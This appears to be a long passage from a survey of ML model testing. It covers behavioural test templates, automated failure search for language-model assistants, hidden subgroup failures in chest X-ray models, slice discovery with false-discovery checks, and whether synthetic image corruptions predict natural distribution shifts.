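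The templates may also be unlike what people write. Few airline passengers would write "I wouldn't say", then mention that it's a Tuesday, then give their opinion of the pilot. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have criticised purpose-built test sets for not resembling real data, and they see tests that alter real text as a partial remedy. But most of the negation results come from sentences written from scratch.

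Both explanations can be true, since a model can lack a skill that its inputs seldom require. The validation results also limit how often SST-2 could have required this skill. BERT mislabelled 8.5% of the validation sentences with a negation. Suppose it failed on 84.8% of those with the negation at the end, as it did in the test. Even if these caused all of its errors on negation, they could make up at most a tenth (8.5/84.8) of the sentences with a negation, and less than 2% of the whole validation set.

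RoBERTa's results fit the idea of a missing skill less well. It failed on only 2.6% of sentences like "The food is not poor", lower than its 6.1% error rate on validation sentences with a negation. Its highest failure rate on a negation test, 95.4%, was on neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private." That result comes mostly from a mismatch between the test and the training data. SST-2 has no neutral label, so RoBERTa had never learned to use one, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted its output as neutral if it gave a probability of between one third and two thirds that the sentence was positive.

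The share of customers' texts that contain a late negation is unknown, so the CheckList result indicates a problem with the commercial services but can't be used to predict its size.

### Five authors and five failure rates

Test results also depend on who writes the test. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, used CheckList on an offensive-content detector built at Microsoft. On a benchmark of 10,000 texts, the detector caught about 80% of the offensive texts, and about 80% of the texts it flagged were offensive. On one annotator's templates, its failure rate ranged from 6% for unsafe content, such as requests for illegal drugs, to 59% for offensive sentences with two typos.

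Bhatt and colleagues then asked four more people to write templates from the same guidelines. The five sets contained 18 to 25 templates each and had almost no examples in common. The same detector's failure rates on the five sets were 38%, 20%, 28%, 26% and 34%. Because all the templates produced offensive text, these rates can be compared with the 20% of offensive texts that the detector missed on the benchmark. They ranged from almost exactly the benchmark's figure to nearly twice as much, depending on who wrote the templates.

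The differences were larger within a single capability. The detector failed on 32% to 46% of the first annotator's negations, depending on the type, but on only 2.6% of the second's and 18% of the third's. A developer with only the second set would have concluded that the detector handled negation well. The overall rates also depend on how many examples the software generates from each template. Nearly half of the first annotator's test examples were variants with typing errors or stray punctuation, and there is no evidence that half of all offensive posts contain such errors.

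The templates contained no harmless text, so a detector that flagged everything would have passed every test. When Bhatt and colleagues retrained the detector on template examples, its failure rates on the templates fell sharply while its benchmark score hardly changed.

### Searching for failures automatically

The annotators in that study wrote five to seven templates an hour and found it hard to invent them from scratch. In more recent tools, one language model writes test inputs for another, and a search algorithm selects what to try next.

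Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, start with questions from an existing benchmark. A language model writes new questions based on them, using web search and short computer programs to check the answers. It either moves to a new topic or makes a small change to an earlier question. The questions form a tree, with each new one attached to the one it came from. To choose which branch to follow from a question *u*, the algorithm gives each question *v* attached to it a score:

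$$\hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here *p̂(v)* is the share of new questions based on *v* that the tested model got wrong, and *N* is the number of times the search has passed through a question. The first term favours branches that have produced many failures, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between them.

Twelve models had error rates ranging from 31% to 90% on 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. Huang and colleagues use these rates to measure how efficiently the search finds failures. The rates would poorly predict errors in use, because the search deliberately returns to topics on which the model has already failed. The model's own failures therefore determine the test's shares *q* in the earlier formula.

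Error rates also depend on which model writes the questions, much as CheckList rates depend on the annotator. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same average error rate, at 31% and 32%. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, Gemini's rate was 56% and GPT-5.2's was 46%.

The tool provides more evidence about how tests find hidden failures. It groups failures by topic and type of error, and a language model then describes what each group has in common. It found ten groups for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with four among the model's failures on the original benchmarks. One group for GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. This may be a real weakness, but it would matter to very few users.

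Human reviewers found that 93.6% of the reference answers they checked were correct. When the reference answer is wrong and the tested model answers correctly, the tool records a false failure, and the search may then look for more failures in that branch. False failures could therefore make up a larger share of the recorded failures than of the questions, especially for strong models that make few real errors.

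### An in-car assistant at BMW

In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) used automated search to test BMW's in-car assistant for finding restaurants, shops and other places. Each test starts as a list of features for a request. Some describe its content, such as the cuisine and minimum rating, and others its style, such as politeness or slang. Another adds a disturbance, such as a missing word or a filler like "hm". A language model then turns the list into a request of up to 12 words.

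The features can be combined in about 11.7 million ways, too many to try them all, so the search works like selective breeding. It starts with 20 random lists of features, sends the requests to the assistant and scores the replies. It then combines features from the lists that led to the worst replies, changes a few at random and tests the new lists. It repeats this for three hours. Across all their experiments, which also covered unsafe replies by language models, Sorokin and colleagues found about 2.5 times as many failures this way as with existing methods.

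The failure count depends on the grading criteria. GPT-4o mini graded the wording of each reply for relevance (weighted 0.55), brevity (0.30) and whether it offered a next step (0.15), and a score below 0.75 counted as a failure. A fully relevant reply that offered a next step but got no points for brevity would score 0.70 and fail, even if the restaurant was right. The grader agreed only moderately with BMW employees, with an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no missed failures.

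*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026) addressed this method's tendency to find many similar failures. The new version keeps an archive of failures and rewards tests whose wording is far from anything in it. It also regularly replaces some of the tests that did not produce failures with new ones.

On BMW's navigation assistant, the original search found an average of 196 failures per run, compared with 147 for the best diversity-guided version and about 125 for random testing. To compare variety, the researchers grouped all the failures by similarity and drew samples of equal size from each method. Across all the systems tested, samples from the original search covered 72% of the groups, and those from the diversity-guided version and random testing each covered 78%. The diversity-guided version matched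 the variety of random testing and usually found more failures. However, on a BMW prototype that controls windows, lights and heating, guided search clearly beat unguided testing with only one of the three language models.

### One expert's judgement of realism

The researchers interviewed one expert for each study to find out whether the failures were realistic. In the navigation study, an expert with seven years' experience looked at nine types of failure and considered all of them possible in the real system. Earlier testing had often found six of the types and had found a seventh in a different form. In one of the two new types, a slightly garbled word made the assistant search for "ae supermarket". In the other, the assistant told the user to apply a technical filter.

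The overlap with earlier findings is some evidence that the search finds real weaknesses, but the expert compared one set of tests with another, not with complaints from drivers. Sorokin and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that their search is especially good at finding the two new types of failure. The search accounted for 60% of the failures of the second type, a smaller share than for six of the other eight types.

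For the car-control prototype, a BMW expert, also with seven years' experience, reviewed 20 tests from each group of failures and again called all the types realistic. Some are easy to imagine in a real car, such as the assistant carrying out only part of a request, or refusing to turn things off because the user had said "kill the fan". Other examples are doubtful. When one user asked the assistant to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", it asked whether to set the cabin to 25°C. The researchers classed this as an unnecessary question, but the request literally meant making the car 25 degrees colder, so checking seems sensible.

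Another example concerns changes that nobody requested. The user asks about temperature, climate control and seat heating, and the assistant also reports that it has closed the windows and switched off the headlights. An example of a different failure type has the same opening request and reply, but in that one the user also complains that the windows are open and the headlights "are blaring". If both examples come from the same test, the user had more or less asked for those changes.

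An expert may find a type of failure realistic without finding the requests realistic, and one person's opinion doesn't show how much experts would disagree. To make the requests more realistic, the researchers reviewed real user interactions when choosing the style features for navigation. Two experts also judged an average of 93.5% of a sample of 50 generated requests valid. But the researchers tested typed text, while drivers speak, and they did not compare the failing requests with a log of what drivers ask for. The studies therefore identify faults for BMW's developers to investigate, but do not estimate how often drivers will encounter them.

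## Hidden subgroups in medical images

CheckList's templates can't produce new X-rays, and a tester may not know which patients a model will fail on. The labels rarely help, since most record only whether a disease is present. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification. One label covers several medically different subgroups, and nobody has recorded which patient belongs to which, so it is hard to spot a subgroup the model fails on. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the middle of the lung and near its edge. The researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subgroups.

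### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays. ChestX-ray14, a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contains 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The pneumothorax label does not distinguish patients who have a drain from those who don't.

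A radiologist reviewed the errors of a public copy of CheXNet, a model trained on this dataset, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled which test X-rays showed a drain and calculated the model's AUC for each group. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. So, given one random X-ray with a pneumothorax and one without, the model ranked the wrong one higher 6% of the time if the patient with the pneumothorax had a drain, and 23% of the time if not.

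When a patient has a drain, doctors have already found and treated the pneumothorax, so a model adds little by detecting it. An automatic warning would be most useful for patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated patients. For a hospital that wants to catch missed cases, the relevant figure is the AUC of 0.77 for cases without a drain.

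The 80% share may be too high. If both groups are compared with the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by each group's share. A share of 80% would give 0.91, but the reported AUC is 0.87, which fits a share of about 60%. The share is 63% in later annotations of the NIH test images, which Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*.

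### Three ways to find a hidden subgroup

In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test images by subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip fracture detection model with an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. The labelling takes a lot of time, and the method can't reveal a subgroup the expert did not think of.

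Error auditing starts with the model's mistakes. An auditor looks through them for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, and then labels only the suspicious subgroup. This takes less work, but the auditor has to notice the pattern, which is hard if the subgroup is rare.

The researchers call the third approach algorithmic measurement. Before a neural network gives its answer, it turns each image into a list of numbers. A clustering program groups images with similar lists, and the tester compares the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person looking at the images in both clusters would probably have noticed the difference.

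The same clustering program did badly on X-rays of bones and joints. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but the disease was only slightly more common in the high-error cluster (12%) than in the low-error one (8%). Clustering can find a subgroup only if its images lie close together in the model's representation.

### Domino, step by step

Slice discovery methods automate more of this work. *Domino* describes one with three steps: embed, slice and describe.

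First, a separate model converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. This model was trained on pairs of images and texts, such as X-rays and their reports, to give similar embeddings to an image and a text that describes it.

The second step divides the images into groups. It assumes that each group *S* has its own typical embedding *z*, its own mix of true labels *y* and its own mix of predictions *ŷ*, and looks for the groups that maximise

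$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,\bigl[P(y_i \mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)\bigr]^{\gamma}$$

If γ is zero, the method groups images by their content alone. With a larger γ, it favours groups whose members also share a true label and a prediction, such as pneumothorax images that the model classified as healthy.

In the third step, the program averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. If that class is pneumothorax, this removes what all pneumothoraces have in common and leaves what is particular to the group. The program then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the remainder.

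Domino's developers tested it on 1,235 cases they created from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had at least one known slice on which a model did badly, because the slice was rare in training, had many wrong labels or lacked a feature that usually accompanied the right answer. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first choice of phrase to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. It did relatively poorly on shortcuts like the chest drain. On photographs with such shortcuts, simply sorting the images by true label and prediction worked better.

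The method therefore missed almost two thirds of the failures its developers knew about. They warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security.

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extended Domino to use radiologists' reports and metadata, the recorded details of each scan. The researchers trained X-ray models with planted failures, then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked images in the best slice belonged to the planted failure. When the failure concerned side-on X-rays, which were rare in training, the count was 6.2 using images alone and 9.1 using metadata alone. The metadata recorded the direction of each X-ray, so this failure was not really hidden. When the failure came from wrong labels, only three of seven combinations of data did better than picking from all the errors at random.

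### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is a set of images, so someone still has to work out what is wrong with the model. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this by showing slices of everyday photographs to 15 computer science students. Each slice contained 20 photographs of one kind of object, and the model had failed to detect the object in many of them. The students described the group of photographs they thought the model did badly on, for example "broccoli on pizza".

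The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description and ran the model on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of that object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the 20 photographs | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
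| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, and a team that acted on a wrong one would collect data or delay a release for no good reason.

The students' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when they matched most of the photographs in a slice. Hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the slices. Radiologists might do better with X-rays, or they might disagree just as much.

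Johnson and colleagues suggest that slices of similar images are misleading because of how programs search for them. Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs both in snow and elsewhere. A program that looks for similar images with many errors may collect the missed signs in snow and leave out the detected ones. Snow will then appear to be causing the errors, although it has no effect on the model's error rate.

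### False discoveries

Chance produces misleading slices too. Suppose a model misreads 10% of X-rays and its errors follow no pattern. A tester divides 2,000 X-rays into 40 slices of 50, so each slice should contain about five errors. The probability that a particular slice contains ten or more is only 2.5%, but the probability that at least one of the 40 does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0245)^{40} \approx 63\%$$

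The tester will probably find a slice with at least twice the normal error rate, and may well think of a medical reason for it. Either a stricter threshold or a check of the slice on new images would prevent most such mistakes. The table compares these rules and also gives each one's chance of detecting a slice on which the model really fails 20% of the time.

| Rule for reporting a slice | Chance of at least one false report | Chance of reporting the real failure |
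|---|---|---|
| At least 10 errors in 50 images | 63% | 56% |
| At least 13 errors in 50 images | 4% | 19% |
| At least 10 errors in 50 images, and again in 50 new ones | 2% | 31% |

Checking slices on new images works better on both counts than the stricter threshold, but the tester has to find and label 50 more images for every slice that passes the first round. Both remedies miss most real failures of this size.

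*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, an audit method that combines a calculated threshold with a check on new examples. The paper applies JANUS to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the statistical problem is the same as with X-rays. The tester lists yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions in half. On the first half, JANUS calculates how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property.

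It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes-or-no values among the questions. A decoy applies to as many questions as the original property but has no real connection to the errors, so decoys show how large a difference chance can produce. For *L* real properties and *K* decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a threshold τ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(\tau) = \frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

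Here *R* is the number of real properties whose difference is at least τ, and *D* is the number of decoys. For example, with 40 real properties and 100 decoys, if five decoys reached the threshold, we would expect about two real properties to reach it by chance. If four real properties reached it, the estimate would be 50%. The program uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on the second half of the questions.

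JANUS confirmed six patterns on 160 questions that were written for the study and involved looking up codes in linked tables. In the largest, the model failed on 65% of questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. A slice-finding program without these checks had reported a group of LongBench questions with a 93% error rate.

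In a separate analysis of LongBench, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points on the first half. Only one stood out from the decoys, and its difference shrank from 36 points on the first half to 5 on the second.

But the lack of confirmed patterns is weak evidence that there were none. The researchers planted one real pattern in simulated data of the same size and counted how often JANUS confirmed it. JANUS confirmed differences of 5 to 15 points in fewer than 10% of trials. It reached 80% only when the difference was about 37 points with as many questions as in the MuSiQue sample, or about 47 points with as many as in the LongBench sample. An audit of 100 or 150 examples can therefore miss failures that would matter a great deal in a hospital.

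The decoys brought no clear benefit. A standard correction for multiple comparisons, followed by the same check on the second half, also confirmed nothing on the benchmarks. When the researchers removed all real patterns in the LongBench setting, the correction produced false reports in 1.4% of trials, compared with 8.5% for the decoys. Some newer slice discovery methods include their own statistical check. *GH-ESD* (2025), for example, tests whether errors become more common as images match the proposed description more closely.

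### Failures that metadata does not record

Hospitals usually record a patient's age and sex, so testers can easily compare those groups, but a model may fail on other groups. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that mammogram models were more likely to miss abnormalities that distorted the structure of the breast tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

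Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, looked for failures linked to the technical properties of an image, such as sharpness and noise. They measured how much of each X-ray consists of coarse shapes and how much of fine detail, then clustered X-rays with similar profiles. They trained their models on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, and tested them on images from Stanford and three other sources. On NIH X-rays, a model that detects fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.86 for every group defined by age, sex and direction of view, but 0.645 for the worst group defined by image profile.

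That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked the worst group and measured its performance on the same images. The group also appears to be the pool they made by merging all clusters of fewer than ten images, since that pool's AUC was 0.19 below the overall 0.835, which gives exactly 0.645. Its images may have little in common except being unusual.

Other results from the study are more convincing. AUC varied more between the clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and labels, sometimes almost twice as much. AUC was also lower on the pooled images in seven of nine combinations of disease and outside dataset, by 2 to 21 points. On Stanford's own X-rays, it was not notably lower for the pool. Technically unusual images may therefore be a particular risk when a model is used at a new hospital, though the researchers found no obvious visual or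 demographic explanation.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) handled missing records by estimating attributes such as age, sex and image quality from the image itself, then correcting the estimates with a small labelled set. The resulting groups are easy to name, but the method can reveal only failures connected to the chosen attributes. They also used the estimated groups in five existing training methods meant to help the worst-performing group. On Stanford X-rays, accuracy for that group rose with four of the methods and fell with the fifth.

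### The drain failure in other hospitals

A slice is less likely to be a fluke if it recurs in another hospital's data. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained new pneumothorax models on 24,000 Stanford X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and the NIH. The table shows their AUCs below those of the CheXNet copy.

| Training data | Test data | With drain | Without drain |
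|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Stanford | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The gap appeared at Stanford too, and it was about twice as large when the Stanford models were tested on NIH images. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) then used a slice discovery method to find the drain pattern in both datasets. The pattern also explained why pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women, which metadata had revealed but not accounted for. On Stanford X-rays, the difference was no longer significant once the researchers made the share of X-rays with drains the same for both sexes. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they used the method to identify a possible new shortcut, the wires of heart monitors. Among X-rays without the disease, wires appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst slice and 10% of a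 sample from the best.

An AUC gap alone does not prove that a model relies on drains, since untreated pneumothoraces could be smaller and harder to see. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, checked this on 6,258 X-rays from Munich, with a recorded size for each pneumothorax. They tested whether another public copy of CheXNet could distinguish X-rays showing a pneumothorax but no drain from X-rays showing a drain but no pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.59 for the smallest pneumothoraces and 0.55 for the largest, so it did little better than guessing even when the disease should have been easiest to see. When the X-rays with a pneumothorax showed drains and those without one did not, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.88.

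The researchers also tested the model on 563 X-rays from the emergency unit, without any tubes. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.79), compared with 0.96 for the combined judgement of three trainee radiologists. The NIH figure for patients without a drain, 0.77, would have been a reasonable forecast of this result, whereas the overall figure of 0.87 was far too high. This is some evidence that test results can predict errors in deployment, but it is a single case, and the researchers ran the model on stored images, not during patient care.

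The failure has persisted in newer models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that had learned from images paired with text. Five did worse on pneumothorax without drains, and the sixth was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another dataset. Pedersen and colleagues later measured a much smaller gap for one of the five, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81. But they had also divided the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain, so they only compared images with the same drain status. The model could not gain from the shortcut in either group, so the small gap is little evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut. Software had labelled the drains in the X-rays without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected.

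Developers can apparently avoid the failure once they know about it. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a program that first locates the lungs and then examines the areas most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It performed about equally well on X-rays with and without chest tubes, and it found pneumothoraces that had gone unnoticed in a large collection of X-rays.

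## Artificial image corruptions as predictors of natural errors

The pneumothorax models did worse on another hospital's X-rays, but developers rarely have labelled images from every place that will use their model. They can more easily alter images they already have, such as by blurring them, and measure how far accuracy falls. This helps predict natural errors only if the models that do best on altered images also do best on naturally different ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked this for 204 models in 213 test conditions.

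### Altered images and new photographs

The models sort photographs into the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a large public dataset. Seventy-eight were standard models, trained on ImageNet without special measures. Most of the others were trained on much more data or with a method meant to make them robust, meaning that they stay accurate when the images change.

The artificial tests included 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and heavy compression. They also included adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm searches for tiny pixel changes that make a particular model fail.

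The natural tests used unmodified images. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs that three of the same researchers and a colleague had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. For two datasets drawn from videos, Taori and colleagues first tested models on a single frame from each clip, then counted a model as wrong if it failed on any of up to 20 similar frames nearby. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one standard model, a ResNet-50, had misclassified.

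### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually more accurate on changed ones too. Taori and colleagues therefore asked whether a model does better under a shift than its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They call this difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β is the accuracy expected under the shift from a standard model with the same acc₁. To find β, the researchers converted the standard models' accuracies to log-odds and fitted a straight line to them.

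Suppose the line for some shift implies that the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right. A hypothetical model with a standard accuracy of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, so its expected odds under the shift are 2 to 1, an accuracy of 66.7%. If it actually gets 72% right, its effective robustness is 5.3 percentage points.

A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily the best choice for deployment. The same line predicts that a model scoring 90% on the standard test will score 81.8% under the shift. If it scores 78% instead, its effective robustness is −3.8 points, but it still makes fewer errors than the first model on both sets of images.

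This happened with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples. On one of the video datasets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than a ResNet-50 without this training.

### Weak correlations, except on video

The table shows how closely effective robustness on the artificial tests correlated with effective robustness on each natural test, excluding the standard models.

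| Natural test | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Single video frames, first dataset | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Single video frames, second dataset | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst of several similar frames, first dataset | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst of several similar frames, second dataset | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Models' robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted their robustness to natural changes in newly collected photographs, but the correlations were much stronger for video. Neighbouring video frames differ only slightly, as do an adversarial example and its original, so artificial tests may predict natural errors better when the artificial and natural changes are similar.

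Some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average. Robustness to changes in brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2, the highest of more than 40 artificial measures. The best of so many measures will look good partly by chance. The correlation also fell to 0.34 when the researchers applied the brightness change directly instead of using a public set of saved, compressed images.

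The results also bear on whether training a model to handle artificial corruptions reduces its natural errors. One ResNet-50 trained on images with noise, altered contrast, motion blur and compression averaged 51.8% accuracy on the corruptions, compared with 42.1% for a baseline ResNet-50. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.4 points higher than the baseline's, and its standard accuracy was 3.4 points lower, so it did worse overall on the new photographs.

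Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a model trained this way lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. Another model, trained on 300 million images, lost slightly more accuracy than expected.

### Choosing a more varied set of corruptions

Averaging a model's scores over many corruptions can give too much weight to one kind of change. If a set contains five types of noise and one change of colour, the average mostly measures robustness to noise. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to correct this by sorting 40 corruptions into groups and drawing equally from each.

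They treated two corruptions as similar if training on one also helped with the other. Let *G*(*a*→*b*) be the improvement on images with corruption *b* after training on corruption *a*, measured in accuracy relative to clean images. The overlap between corruptions 1 and 2 is then

$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G(1\to 2)}{G(2\to 2)} + \frac{G(2\to 1)}{G(1\to 1)}\right)\right\}$$

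If training on noise helps with blur half as much as training on blur does, and training on blur helps with noise half as much as training on noise does, their overlap score is 0.5. A clustering program used these scores to sort the corruptions into six groups. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is a mixture.

Laugros and colleagues then generated thousands of random test sets from the groups. For each set, they calculated the correlation between 21 models' average loss of accuracy on its corruptions and their loss on each of five natural datasets. Sets of six corruptions had a mean correlation of 0.668 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.716 when they came from all six. With three corruptions from each of the six groups, the mean rose to 0.748. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of 15 corruptions, reached 0.702.

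The improvement depended on the natural dataset. For artistic renditions of objects, the correlation was 0.707 with the balanced sets and 0.565 with ImageNet-C. For ImageNetV2, the correlation was higher with ImageNet-C (0.857) than with the balanced sets (0.785).

These figures do not refute Taori and colleagues' finding of a correlation of only 0.25 between corruptions and ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy, which tends to be smaller for better models whatever the shift. They report that their models had similar standard accuracies, but the models ranged from the small ResNet-18 to much larger ones. Some of the correlation they found may therefore reflect general quality, which a developer could measure with the standard test alone. The balanced sets are a sensible improvement on ImageNet-C, but the study doesn't show how much predictive value they add to the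 standard score.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested models that label each pixel of a street scene, for instance as road or car. The models' average raw scores on 15 artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with their raw scores in real bad weather and at night. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, 0.349 between artificial and real fog, and 0.270 between altered brightness and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. The paper concludes that artificial corruptions can replace collecting real images, but the results for individual conditions are evidence against this.

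### Accuracy on the line

A model's standard score, its accuracy on held-out data from the training source, is often an excellent predictor of its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on a suitably stretched scale, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line.

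The line relating original accuracy to shifted accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy for 219 models on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% on satellite images taken several years after the training images. The models usually lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount.

Miller and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how such a line can arise. Two classes form round clouds of points in *d* dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A classifier with weights θ, scaled to length one, separates them with a flat boundary. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres a distance *c* in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

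$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{c}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero and all the classifiers fall near one line. If α/γ is 0.7, for example, a model with 84% standard accuracy gets about 76% under the shift, and one with 98% gets about 92%.

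The last term matters if the shift affects the features a model relies on. Models with the same standard accuracy but different weights can then differ greatly in accuracy on the shifted data. Behavioural tests often create such a shift deliberately, as HANS does for models that rely on word overlap.

The line also fails on some natural shifts. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a new one. Models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95%, so a developer could not have predicted a model's score at the new hospital from its standard accuracy alone. Models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from other models on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places.

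Random noise added to small photographs also broke the pattern, and the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the relationship can even reverse when errors in the training labels occur together with many irrelevant features, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse under a shift.

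### Opposite trends within an average

Models' average accuracies can fall along a line even when the models differ greatly on particular kinds of image. Suppose model A has a standard accuracy of 80% and model B 90%. In deployment, nine tenths of the images are daylight photographs, on which A scores 75% and B 87%. The rest are infrared, on which A scores 60% and B 40%. Overall, A gets 73.5% right and B 82.3%. B is therefore better both on the standard test and in overall use, but A is the better choice for someone who works only at night, with infrared images.

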